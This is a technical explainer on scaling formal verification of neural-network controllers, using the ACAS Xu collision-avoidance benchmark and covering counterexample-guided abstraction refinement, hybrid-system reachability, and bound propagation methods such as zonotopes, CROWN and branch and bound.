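# Can abstraction refinement make the verification of learned controllers and agents scale?

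## What does it mean to verify a learned controller?

Verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input or starting state in a given set. Testing shows this only for the inputs tried. Abstraction refinement is one way to make such proofs practical. The program that searches for the proof, called the verifier, analyses a simpler model of the system, called an abstraction. The abstraction includes everything the real system can do and possibly more, so if it is safe, the real system is safe too. If the proof fails, the verifier refines the abstraction by adding detail and tries again.

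A controller, or policy, is the component that maps what is known about the current state to an action, such as a turn or a braking force. Engineers train a learned controller from data instead of programming it by hand, and here it is always a neural network.

Most of the networks in this field are feedforward networks with ReLU activations. Numbers enter at one end and pass through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. With Vᵢ for the values in layer i, Wᵢ for the weights and Bᵢ for the biases, every hidden layer computes

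Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

and the output layer does the same without the ReLU. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons with the values max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output y = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x). An input of 3 gives 3, and an input of −3 gives 6. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its number on) or inactive (it outputs zero), and once those states are fixed the whole network is an ordinary linear function. The difficulty of verification comes from not knowing which combination of states applies.

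### The standing example: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it uses the positions, speeds and headings of the drone (the ownship) and a nearby aircraft (the intruder) to issue one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. Its designers computed scores for the five advisories in advance, for 120 million combinations of these inputs, and stored them in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table took up over 2 gigabytes, even after the designers had removed enough entries to shrink it by a factor of 180. They estimated that older certified aircraft computers would need a version smaller than 120 megabytes, so they trained neural networks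 to reproduce the scores.

The version that verification researchers use consists of 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

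Two further quantities, the previous advisory (five values) and the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values), determine which network runs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The controller selects the advisory with the lowest score.

The ACAS Xu networks were an early prototype. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the decision logic still consists of large tables, and neural networks are one proposed way among others to compress them. The networks matter because Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of them in *Reluplex*, a paper named after its verification algorithm. Each network had 300 hidden neurons, while earlier dedicated tools had managed only 10 to 20. ACAS Xu became the field's first benchmark as a result.

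One of its ten properties, φ₃, covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. In that situation "clear of conflict" must never be the best-scoring advisory. In symbols, with y_COC for the score of "clear of conflict" and y_a for the score of advisory a:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then y_COC > minₐ y_a

Katz and colleagues proved φ₃ for all 42 networks they tested it on, in a little under eight hours of total computing time. The benchmark is still in use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 186 ACAS Xu problems built from the original ten properties, each with a 116-second limit. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

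### From one output to all time

φ₃ constrains a single evaluation of a network. It does not show that the aircraft miss each other, and a little arithmetic makes the gap plain. At the speeds in φ₃ the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in under a second. In that time a strong turn shifts the ownship sideways by less than 30 feet, while a near mid-air collision means any horizontal distance below 500 feet at the same altitude. If the two aircraft are level, every state that φ₃ covers ends in a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises.

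To prove collision avoidance, the verifier has to model the plant, the physical system that the controller acts on. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes each aircraft by its position (x, y), speed v and heading h, with the equations ẋ = v cos h and ẏ = v sin h. The advisory sets the ownship's turn rate for the next second, and then the network runs again on the new positions. The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which each step's output becomes the next step's input. If π is the controller and F gives the plant's motion over one control period, the state s evolves as sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

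This loop is also a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with discrete switches between modes. The aircraft move continuously, but the turn rate jumps between five values, and control switches from one network to another as τ and the previous advisory change.

Researchers ask three different questions about such systems. The easiest is the open-loop question, which leaves the plant out:

∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∉ U

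No input x in the set X makes the network f produce an output in the unsafe set U. φ₃ has this form. In Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tools for this question count as the most mature class. Bounded safety brings in the closed loop for a fixed number of steps k:

∀s₀ ∈ S₀, ∀t ∈ {0, …, k}: sₜ ∉ B

From no starting state in S₀ does the system enter the set B of bad states within k steps. Unbounded safety removes the limit:

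∀s₀ ∈ S₀, ∀t ≥ 0: sₜ ∉ B

From no starting state in S₀ does the system ever enter B.

Safety over unbounded time is, in theory, much harder to verify than safety over bounded time. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies ReLU controllers in environments whose behaviour is piecewise linear. It shows that an algorithm can always settle the bounded question, though this may take an enormous amount of computation. No algorithm can settle every unbounded case, because a controller and environment of this kind can simulate an arbitrary computer program, and whether an arbitrary program halts is undecidable. This still leaves room for proofs about particular systems, and *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) presents a framework that handles both bounded and unbounded properties.

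### Why testing is not enough

An ACAS Xu network takes continuous inputs, so any number of tests leaves gaps between the tested points. Even when its five inputs are stored as 32-bit numbers, they allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or roughly 10⁴⁸. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

Bak and Tran found collisions that a test of that size misses. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. Their verifier worked backwards from collision states to the starting states that lead there, and it usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran confirmed that the collisions were real by replaying the starting states on the original networks. In one collision, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned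 it back into it.

They then ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the vertical separation shrinking during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million flights. The fastest ownship in any of those seven flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the verifier had found a collision at 964. Random testing would probably have revealed that the system was unsafe, but it gave a misleading idea of under which conditions. Even if it had found no collisions, that would not have proved the system safe.

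### What a verifier can answer

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Verified" means that it proved the property. "Falsified" means that it found a counterexample, which is an input or starting state that violates the property. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time. All three occurred in the first ACAS Xu experiments. Besides φ₃, Katz and colleagues proved φ₁ for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. φ₁ limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow. They falsified φ₈ with an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and proposed retraining the network. The result was unknown for φ₇, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large and covers almost every possible input.

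A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no. Soundness is essential, since a verifier without it is only a test. The scoring at VNN-COMP reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Completeness is less essential, and many useful tools lack it.

Strictly speaking, soundness and completeness describe an algorithm on paper. Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues ran it in floating-point arithmetic for speed and said that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. The problem persists, and Kaulen and colleagues report counterexamples that violate a property on one machine but satisfy it on another.

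An abstraction keeps a verifier sound but makes it return "unknown" more often. The outputs that a network can produce are like an irregular ink blot on a sheet of paper, and the unsafe outputs are like a shaded strip along one edge. The verifier cannot trace the blot exactly, so it draws a rectangle that is certain to contain it. If the rectangle stays clear of the strip, so does the blot, and the verifier returns "verified". If the rectangle overlaps the strip, the overlap may or may not contain ink, so the verifier returns "unknown". A rectangle that is much too large is more likely to overlap the strip and produce an "unknown", but it can never produce a false "verified" because it still contains the whole blot.

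The two-neuron network above gives a numerical example of this. When x is between −1 and 1, y always stays below 2.5, since its largest value is 2, at x = −1. An abstraction that records only the range of each hidden neuron separately can't prove this. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the abstraction allows y = 1 + 2·1 = 3. This violation is a spurious counterexample because both neurons would have to equal 1 at once, and x cannot be positive and negative together. Splitting the inputs at zero makes the proof succeed, because the first neuron is always 0 when x ≤ 0, so y is at most 2, and the second is always 0 when x ≥ 0, so y is at most 1. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses spurious counterexamples to determine where to add detail.

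### Three ways to fail

That repair took one split. Larger systems need many more, and the most familiar reason verifiers fail is that they have too many cases to check. Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of combinations, which for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex needed far fewer (about 1.5 million splits for all its proofs of φ₁), but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A closed loop adds more cases, because the verifier often has to divide up the states as well. Bak and Tran began with a coarse grid that cut the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces. The grid divides five continuous quantities (two position coordinates, two speeds and a heading), so halving every cell width multiplies the count by about 32. The literature calls this growth state explosion.

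A verifier can also fail because its bounds are too loose: the enclosure contains so many states the system can't reach that it always overlaps the unsafe region. Closed loops make this worse because any excess in the enclosure after one step becomes part of the input to the next. Marzari and colleagues note that this excess grows with the time horizon. The usual remedy is to split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. This tightens the bounds but adds cases, so fixing loose bounds often brings the verifier closer to having too many cases to check.

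Verification can also fail for lack of a usable specification, meaning a precise statement of what to prove and for which inputs, and more computing power does not fix this. ACAS Xu shows a mild form of the problem. Property φ₂ requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues falsified it on 35 of 36 networks, then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn "clear of conflict" can score worst even with the intruder far away. The verifier's result was correct, but the property was wrong. Yet ACAS Xu is a favourable case, because its five inputs all have physical units and a collision can be defined as a distance in feet. Nobody has a comparable formula for "every image that shows a pedestrian" or "every harmful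 request".

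## How does counterexample-guided abstraction refinement work?

A CEGAR verifier starts with a coarse abstraction and adds detail only where a failed proof shows it is needed. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed the method in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) to check computer chip designs. Robert Kurshan had already used counterexamples to refine models in 1994, but his technique could only include a variable in full or leave it out, while CEGAR can keep part of a variable's information. Other researchers later applied the method to neural networks and learned policies.

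### The loop

The simplest case is a system with finitely many states, some of them starting states and some of them unsafe. Transitions connect each state to the states that can follow it. The verifier works as follows:

1. It groups the states into blocks. Each block is one state of the abstraction.
2. It adds a transition from block A to block B if any state in A has a transition to any state in B. A block counts as a starting block if it contains a starting state, and as unsafe if it contains an unsafe state.
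3. It searches for a path from a starting block to an unsafe block. If there is none, it returns "verified".
4. If there is such a path, it replays the path in the real system. It takes the starting states in the path's first block, computes their successors, keeps those that lie in the next block, and continues like this to the last block. If it arrives at an unsafe state, it returns "falsified".
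5. If the replay does not arrive at an unsafe state, the path is a spurious counterexample. The verifier splits a block to rule the path out and goes back to step 2.

With B₁, …, Bₙ for the blocks on the path, I for the set of starting states and post(S) for all successors of the states in S, the replay computes

S₁ = B₁ ∩ I, and then Sᵢ = post(Sᵢ₋₁) ∩ Bᵢ

The counterexample is real exactly when Sₙ contains an unsafe state.

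Suppose the replay reaches block Bᵢ but cannot continue because none of the states it reached there has a transition to Bᵢ₊₁. Some other state in Bᵢ must have one, or the abstraction would have no transition from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁. The verifier puts the reached states and the states that caused this false transition into separate blocks. Any remaining states can go on either side. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest new blocks is NP-hard, so their program uses a quick rule that keeps the remaining states with the ones that caused the false transition.

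### What the loop guarantees

If the abstraction is safe, so is the real system, and the proof takes only a few lines. Write α(s) for the block that contains state s. Suppose the real system could reach an unsafe state by some path

s₀ → s₁ → … → sₘ

Then α(s₀) is a starting block, because it contains s₀. The abstraction has a transition from each α(sᵢ) to α(sᵢ₊₁), because sᵢ has a transition to sᵢ₊₁. α(sₘ) is unsafe, because it contains sₘ. So the abstraction contains a path from a starting block to an unsafe one. If the verifier finds no such path, the real system has no path to an unsafe state.

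The loop always ends on a finite system because every refinement adds at least one block, and there can never be more blocks than states. In the worst case, the abstraction ends up with one block per state, so it is no smaller than the original system.

Clarke and colleagues tested counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) on large chip designs, including a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 one-bit memory elements, which allow up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states. Two leading model checkers, programs that search all the states of a finite system, failed on it. The CEGAR verifier simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined three times and found a bug that nobody had noticed. Fujitsu's engineers had made the task easier by cutting the design by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600.

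### A worked example

One example is a system with states 0 to 7 that starts at 0 and adds 2 modulo 8 at each step. State 7 is unsafe. The system is safe because it only visits 0, 2, 4 and 6.

The verifier begins with the blocks {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. The abstraction has a transition from the lower block to the upper one because 2 leads to 4. The upper block contains 7, so the verifier finds the counterexample {0, 1, 2, 3} → {4, 5, 6, 7}. It replays the counterexample from 0, whose only successor, 2, is not in the upper block, so the counterexample is spurious. The verifier then splits 0 from the rest of its block, which leaves {0}, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7}.

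The verifier now finds the path {0} → {1, 2, 3} → {4, 5, 6, 7}. This time the replay reaches the last block, through states 0, 2 and 4. But 4 is not the unsafe state, so this counterexample is spurious too. The verifier splits 4 from the rest of its block, which gives {0}, {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5, 6, 7}.

The proof still fails, because 3 leads to 5 and the abstraction does not distinguish 3 from 2. Two more refinements split off 2 and then 6. The blocks are now {0}, {2}, {4}, {6}, {1, 3} and {5, 7}, and the only path from {0} goes through the other single-state blocks and back to {0}. The verifier returns "verified" after four refinements, with six blocks.

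The predicate "x is even" also proves that the system can't reach 7, using two blocks. Adding 2 to an even number modulo 8 gives an even number, so there is no transition from {0, 2, 4, 6} to {1, 3, 5, 7}. The system starts in the even block, and 7 is in the odd one. If there were a million states instead of eight, and the last one were unsafe, splitting off single states would take 500,000 refinements, while the even-odd abstraction would still have two blocks. How much computation CEGAR needs therefore depends less on the number of states than on whether the verifier finds the right predicate.

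### Predicate abstraction and software

Predicate abstraction builds the blocks from predicates, which are statements about the state that are either true or false, such as "x is even" or "x < y". Two states belong to the same block if every predicate has the same truth value in both, so k predicates give at most 2ᵏ blocks. To refine the abstraction, the verifier adds a predicate that rules out the spurious counterexample.

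This method suits programs because their correctness often depends on a few simple relations between variables. In a standard example, a device driver must never release a lock it does not hold. The driver runs a loop. On each pass, it takes the lock and copies a counter n into a variable called old. If a request is waiting, the driver handles it, releases the lock and adds 1 to n. The loop ends when n = old, and the driver then releases the lock.

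With the single predicate "the driver holds the lock", the verifier finds a violation in which the driver handles a request, releases the lock, leaves the loop and releases the lock again. The replay fails because handling the request made n larger than old, so the loop can't end there. Adding the predicate "n = old" completes the proof. Each line of the program now has at most four blocks, however many values n can take.

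Microsoft's SLAM project is probably the best-known industrial success of CEGAR. It used the approach to check that Windows device drivers follow the operating system's rules, and Microsoft later gave the tool to driver developers as part of its Static Driver Verifier.

Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report the results of the field's annual competition, which included 36,402 verification tasks in C and allowed each verifier 15 minutes of processor time per task. A verifier earns 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly identified violation, and loses 32 for a wrong proof. CPAchecker, which combines CEGAR with many other techniques, scored 27,979 out of a possible 60,609 overall, but only 1,496 out of 7,140 on tasks from real software systems, which include Linux device drivers. Mopsa, a tool based on abstract interpretation,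 scored lower overall, with 22,079, but higher on real software, with 2,746. Both tools therefore earned less than two-fifths of the points for real software, 26 years after the original CEGAR paper. Because CPAchecker uses so many techniques, its score doesn't isolate the contribution of CEGAR.

### Replaying a counterexample through differential equations

A verifier can compute a program's next state directly from the code, but it has to derive a hybrid system's next state from differential equations, which often have no exact solution. It also has to do this for a whole set of states at once. Two groups independently extended CEGAR to hybrid systems in 2003.

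*Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, 2003) explains its method with a car that drives along a straight road beside a canal. The state is the car's sideways position x, its heading γ and a timer. The middle of the road is x = 0, the left border begins at x = −1, and the canal begins at x = −2. The car drives at a constant speed of 2, so ẋ = −2 sin γ. When it enters the left border, the controller turns it right at π/4 radians per second. The car starts somewhere on the road, heading at most π/4 to either side of straight ahead.

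The first abstraction has roughly one block per mode of the controller and ignores the equations of motion, so it allows the car to go from "go ahead" to "left border" and from there into the canal. To replay this path, the verifier computes the states in which the car can enter the left border, then checks whether any trajectory from those states reaches x = −2. The worst case is a car that enters at the steepest angle, π/4. It follows an arc with a radius of 2/(π/4) ≈ 2.55 and moves another 2.55 × (1 − cos(π/4)) ≈ 0.75 to the left before it is parallel to the road. It therefore gets only to x ≈ −1.75 and stays out of the canal. The counterexample is spurious, so the verifier deletes the transition.

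The verifier usually has to enclose such sets in larger ones, so a replay may fail to show that a counterexample is spurious, and the result is then "unknown". Clarke and colleagues suggest redesigning the system in that case, because a tight enclosure that still touches the unsafe states means the safety margin is very thin.

Enclosing all the trajectories in polyhedra (flat-sided shapes) is accurate but slow, so the verifier first tries a faster test, which searches for the smallest distance between any trajectory and the target set. If that distance is greater than zero, the transition is impossible. The car example took 185 seconds with polyhedra alone. Trying the faster test first reduced this to 69 seconds, and checking short fragments of each counterexample before the whole path reduced it to 20. The group also verified an adaptive cruise control with three continuous variables and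 eight normal modes. This took 43 seconds and 15 abstract states, compared with 728 seconds for CheckMate, an earlier tool.

Alur, Dang and Ivančić (2003), in *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*, used predicates instead. Their method requires linear dynamics, and each predicate is a flat boundary that cuts the state space in two. If a counterexample is spurious, the verifier looks for new boundaries that separate the states it reached from those that could have continued along the path. Their largest example was a cruise controller with five continuous variables and eight modes. They proved that it avoids a collision if the cars start far enough apart, and found a real collision for a shorter starting distance. They did not report run times.

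Their thermostat example shows how much the choice of predicates matters. It has two continuous variables, temperature and a clock, and three modes. If a person adds one well-chosen predicate comparing the clock with zero, the proof needs ten predicates and 35 abstract states. The automatic procedure added 19 predicates over three rounds, such as 0.979265·Temp + 0.202584·clock ≤ 9.34423, and its proof needed 28 predicates and 358 abstract states. The geometric rule for choosing boundaries eliminates each counterexample without finding the simple fact that makes the system safe, much as splitting off single states misses the even numbers.

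### Why refinement may never end

A hybrid system has infinitely many states, so the verifier can keep splitting blocks forever. No refinement rule can prevent this in general, because the underlying problem is undecidable. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) proves this even for simple systems. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks that all run at the same speed and that a transition can reset to zero. An algorithm can always determine whether a timed automaton can reach a given state. No algorithm can do this for every such machine once a single stopwatch, a clock that the machine can pause, is added.

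Stopwatches are a special case of rectangular automata, in which each mode keeps every variable's rate of change within a fixed interval. As Mitra explains in *Reachability analysis*, the undecidability proof for this class uses two-counter machines, which are programs that can only increase, decrease and test two whole numbers but can still carry out any computation. A rectangular automaton can store the two numbers in continuous variables and imitate the program step by step, entering a chosen mode exactly when the program halts. Reachability is therefore undecidable, for the same reason that unbounded safety is undecidable for the ReLU controllers Akintunde and colleagues studied.

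Some safe systems therefore have no finite abstraction that a verifier could use to prove them safe. If every safe rectangular automaton had one, a verifier could search in parallel for a path to an unsafe mode and for a finite abstraction that proves safety. One search would always succeed, so reachability would be decidable, which it is not. On a safe system with no such abstraction, a CEGAR verifier either refines forever or stops without an answer.

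Even when a finite proof exists, the wrong kind of refinement can fail to find it. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter about strings of the letters M, I and U. Starting from MI, a player may add a U after a final I, double everything after the initial M, replace III with U, or delete UU. The question is whether the player can ever produce MU. Refinement based on the exact successors of each string would never end. But grouping the strings into three blocks, by the number of I's modulo 3, shows that the player can't. The remainder starts at 1, doubling switches it between 1 and 2, and the other rules leave it unchanged, so it can never become 0, as MU would require.

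### From discrete abstractions to reachable sets

Building a discrete abstraction of a hybrid system takes a lot of computation because the verifier must analyze the differential equations separately for each transition between blocks. The system can also stay in a block for any length of time, so the verifier has to consider trajectories of unlimited duration. Prabhakar, Duggirala and colleagues (2013) point out in *Hybrid Automata-based CEGAR for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* that for linear differential equations there are efficient ways to approximate the states reachable within a limited time, but none for unlimited time.

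The tool HARE uses simpler hybrid systems as abstractions. It merges modes, leaves out variables and rounds constants, then restores detail when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. For rectangular automata, HARE always finds a violation if one exists, but it may run forever on a safe system. It always terminates for the subclass in which every variable gets a new value whenever its permitted rates change.

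HARE did best on systems with several components running in parallel. In one test, two robots moved on a 14 × 14 grid, which gives 196² = 38,416 combined modes and four continuous variables. HARE reduced the modes to 49 and finished in 7 seconds, while HyTech, a tool that analyses the full model, took 347 seconds. With a single robot on a 15 × 15 grid, HARE was slower than HyTech (1.25 seconds versus 0.27) because checking counterexamples took longer than analysing the whole system. None of the test systems had more than six continuous variables, and their dynamics were much simpler than the aircraft equations in ACAS Xu.

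Much of the field moved to computing reachable sets directly. The verifier starts with the set of initial states, encloses everything the system can reach in the next short interval, and repeats this up to a time limit. It does not have to divide the whole state space in advance or compute transitions for regions the system never enters, which matters more with every added variable because of state explosion. This approach also suits digital controllers, which choose a new action at fixed intervals, because the verifier only has to follow the motion from one action to the next.

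The older approach, finite abstraction, can prove safety for all time, whereas computing the reachable set up to a time limit normally proves safety only up to that limit. Alur and colleagues also found that their abstraction ran faster and used less memory than d/dt, a tool that computes reachable sets, partly because it applied the demanding calculations to fixed blocks instead of increasingly complicated shapes. Bak and Tran combined the two approaches in their analysis of ACAS Xu, dividing the collision states into cells and then computing reachable sets from those cells.

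Scale remains the main obstacle for finite abstractions. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, writes that current algorithms either build small abstractions slowly or build large ones quickly. He recommends proof certificates as an alternative. A safety certificate is a function of the state, for example one that is positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, together with a proof that no step of the system can change the function from positive to negative. The certificate proves safety for unlimited time without grouping states into blocks, but the verifier has to find a suitable function, just as CEGAR has to find a suitable predicate.

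## How does abstract interpretation bound what a network can do?

Most neural network verifiers rely on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 to analyse computer programs. These verifiers run the network on sets of values rather than single values, using rules that keep every possible value. They use this approach because a network has continuous inputs and often thousands of hidden values, whereas the original CEGAR method, which groups states into blocks, suits systems with discrete states.

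The verifier first needs an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes such as boxes. It also needs a rule for every operation in the network. The rule takes a shape that contains all possible inputs of the operation and returns a shape that contains all its possible outputs. If f is the operation, f♯ its rule and γ(A) the set of points in shape A, the rule is sound when

f(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(f♯(A)) for every shape A

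A chain of sound rules is also sound, so the verifier can pass one shape through the network layer by layer and check whether the final shape contains an unsafe output.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) introduced a tool of the same name that applies abstract interpretation to deep networks. An abstraction-refinement method from 2010 had succeeded only on a network with six neurons, while AI2 handled image classifiers with 53,000 neurons. In one problem, each of the 84 bright pixels in a picture of a handwritten 8 could independently become brighter, which allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different pictures. AI2 proved in a single pass that the network classifies all of them as an 8.

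### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the main domains. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and

a = ReLU(x + 0.5), b = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = a − b

The output y is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so its true maximum is 1. A verifier that can't calculate this maximum directly has to find an upper bound, and the closer the bound is to 1, the more properties it can prove.

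Intervals, the simplest domain, record only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here a ranges from 0 to 1.5 and b from 0 to 0.5, so y is at most 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. The real network can't reach that value, because a = 1.5 requires x = 1, where b is 0.5.

Zonotopes keep some of the connection between a and b. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms that vary between −1 and 1, and values that depend on the same input share noise terms. Geometrically, it is a flat-sided shape that is symmetric about its centre. Weighted sums of zonotopes are exact, but ReLU bends the shape, so the verifier has to enclose the bend. A common rule encloses it between two parallel lines:

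0.75x + 0.375 ≤ a ≤ 0.75x + 0.75
0.25x − 0.125 ≤ b ≤ 0.25x + 0.25

Subtracting the lower line for b from the upper line for a gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.875, which is at most 1.375.

On real networks the difference can be much larger. Gehr and colleagues tried to prove 60 brightening properties of a digit classifier with 1,800 neurons. They proved 11 with intervals, 43 with zonotopes, and 45 with unions of up to 64 zonotopes. Reluplex proved none within an hour per property, though it disproved some, which AI2 can't do. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, a later tool with zonotope rules designed for neural networks. DeepZ reached a verification accuracy of 97% on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, taking 133 seconds on average. Its proofs also account for floating-point rounding.

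General polyhedra, which can have any number of flat sides at any angle, are more precise than zonotopes but far too slow. AI2 took several days with them even on its smallest networks. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, which combines polyhedra with intervals and keeps just one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, which works in much the same way. Zonotopes and linear bounds are both still in use. Of the competition tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes and α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds.

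Suppose a neuron's input z ranges from l to u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive, so in both cases it is linear and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and the verifier replaces it with two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU curve, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is the lowest straight line that never falls below the curve. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1, since it never rises above the curve at any of these slopes.

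In the example, the upper line for a is 0.75(x + 1) and the lower line for b is α(x − 0.5). Therefore

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − α(x − 0.5) = (0.75 − α)x + 0.75 + 0.5α

With α = 0 the bound is 1.5, no better than the interval bound and worse than the zonotope bound. With α = 0.75 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is 1.125. A popular rule sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the line and the curve. For b that means α = 0, because its range extends further below zero than above it. This slope is good for b on its own but gives a looser bound on the output.

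In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. To get a lower bound on the output, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then substitutes the formula for the layer before and repeats this until only the inputs remain. The result has the form

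F(x) ≥ w·x + c for every x in the input box

The verifier minimizes the right-hand side by taking the lowest value of each input whose coefficient in w is positive and the highest value of each input whose coefficient is negative. Because the bound is a formula in the inputs, it preserves relationships between neurons that intervals lose.

Before it can draw the lines, the verifier needs the range [l, u] of every hidden neuron, which it finds by treating each neuron in turn as the output. Zhang and colleagues could still bound a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. An earlier method required the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Dropping this requirement let them prove that input changes up to 26% larger were harmless. The same approach works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, as long as the verifier can find a line above and a line below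 the curve.

### Optimising the slopes

Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the verifier can search for the α that gives the tightest one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that trains networks. The method is now called α-CROWN. The search can stop before it finds the best slopes, because the bound will still be valid, only looser.

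Many earlier verifiers computed the bound with a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. A linear program can use several lower lines for a neuron at once, so its bounds are usually tighter than those from a single slope fixed in advance. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved that the best slopes give exactly the linear program's answer if both methods use the same ranges for the hidden neurons. α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the linear program because it also adjusts the slopes used to compute those ranges, while the linear program takes the ranges as given.

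In the example, the best bound either method can reach is 1.125. At x = 0.5, the lower line for b is zero whatever its slope, and the upper line for a is 1.125, so no choice of α can lower the bound further. To get a bound closer to 1, the verifier has to split the problem.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound combines fast bounds with splitting:

1. The verifier bounds the output over the whole input set. If the bound proves the property, it returns "verified".
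2. If the bound is too loose, the verifier looks for a real counterexample, and returns "falsified" if it finds one.
3. Otherwise, it splits the problem into two cases and bounds each separately.
4. It drops every case it has proved and keeps splitting the others. When no cases remain, it returns "verified". If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

In the example, one split at x = 0.5 makes the bound exact. For x ≤ 0.5, b is always 0 and a ranges only from 0 to 1. The upper line for a becomes (x + 1)/1.5, which is at most 1. For x ≥ 0.5, both neurons are active, so y = (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) = 1.

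The same split doesn't tighten the interval bound. For x between 0.5 and 1, a ranges from 1 to 1.5 and b from 0 to 0.5, so the bound on y is still 1.5. In this region, a piece of width w always gives a bound of 1 + w. To prove y < 1.01, a verifier using intervals would have to cut the region into more than 50 pieces. Tighter bounds take more computation per case but can greatly reduce the number of cases.

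Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe two common ways to choose which input to split. One is to halve the longest side of the input box. The other is to halve the side with the largest |wₖ|(uₖ − lₖ), which is the side's length times the absolute value of its coefficient in the linear bound, and this usually works better. Neither is practical for images. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving each of them once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

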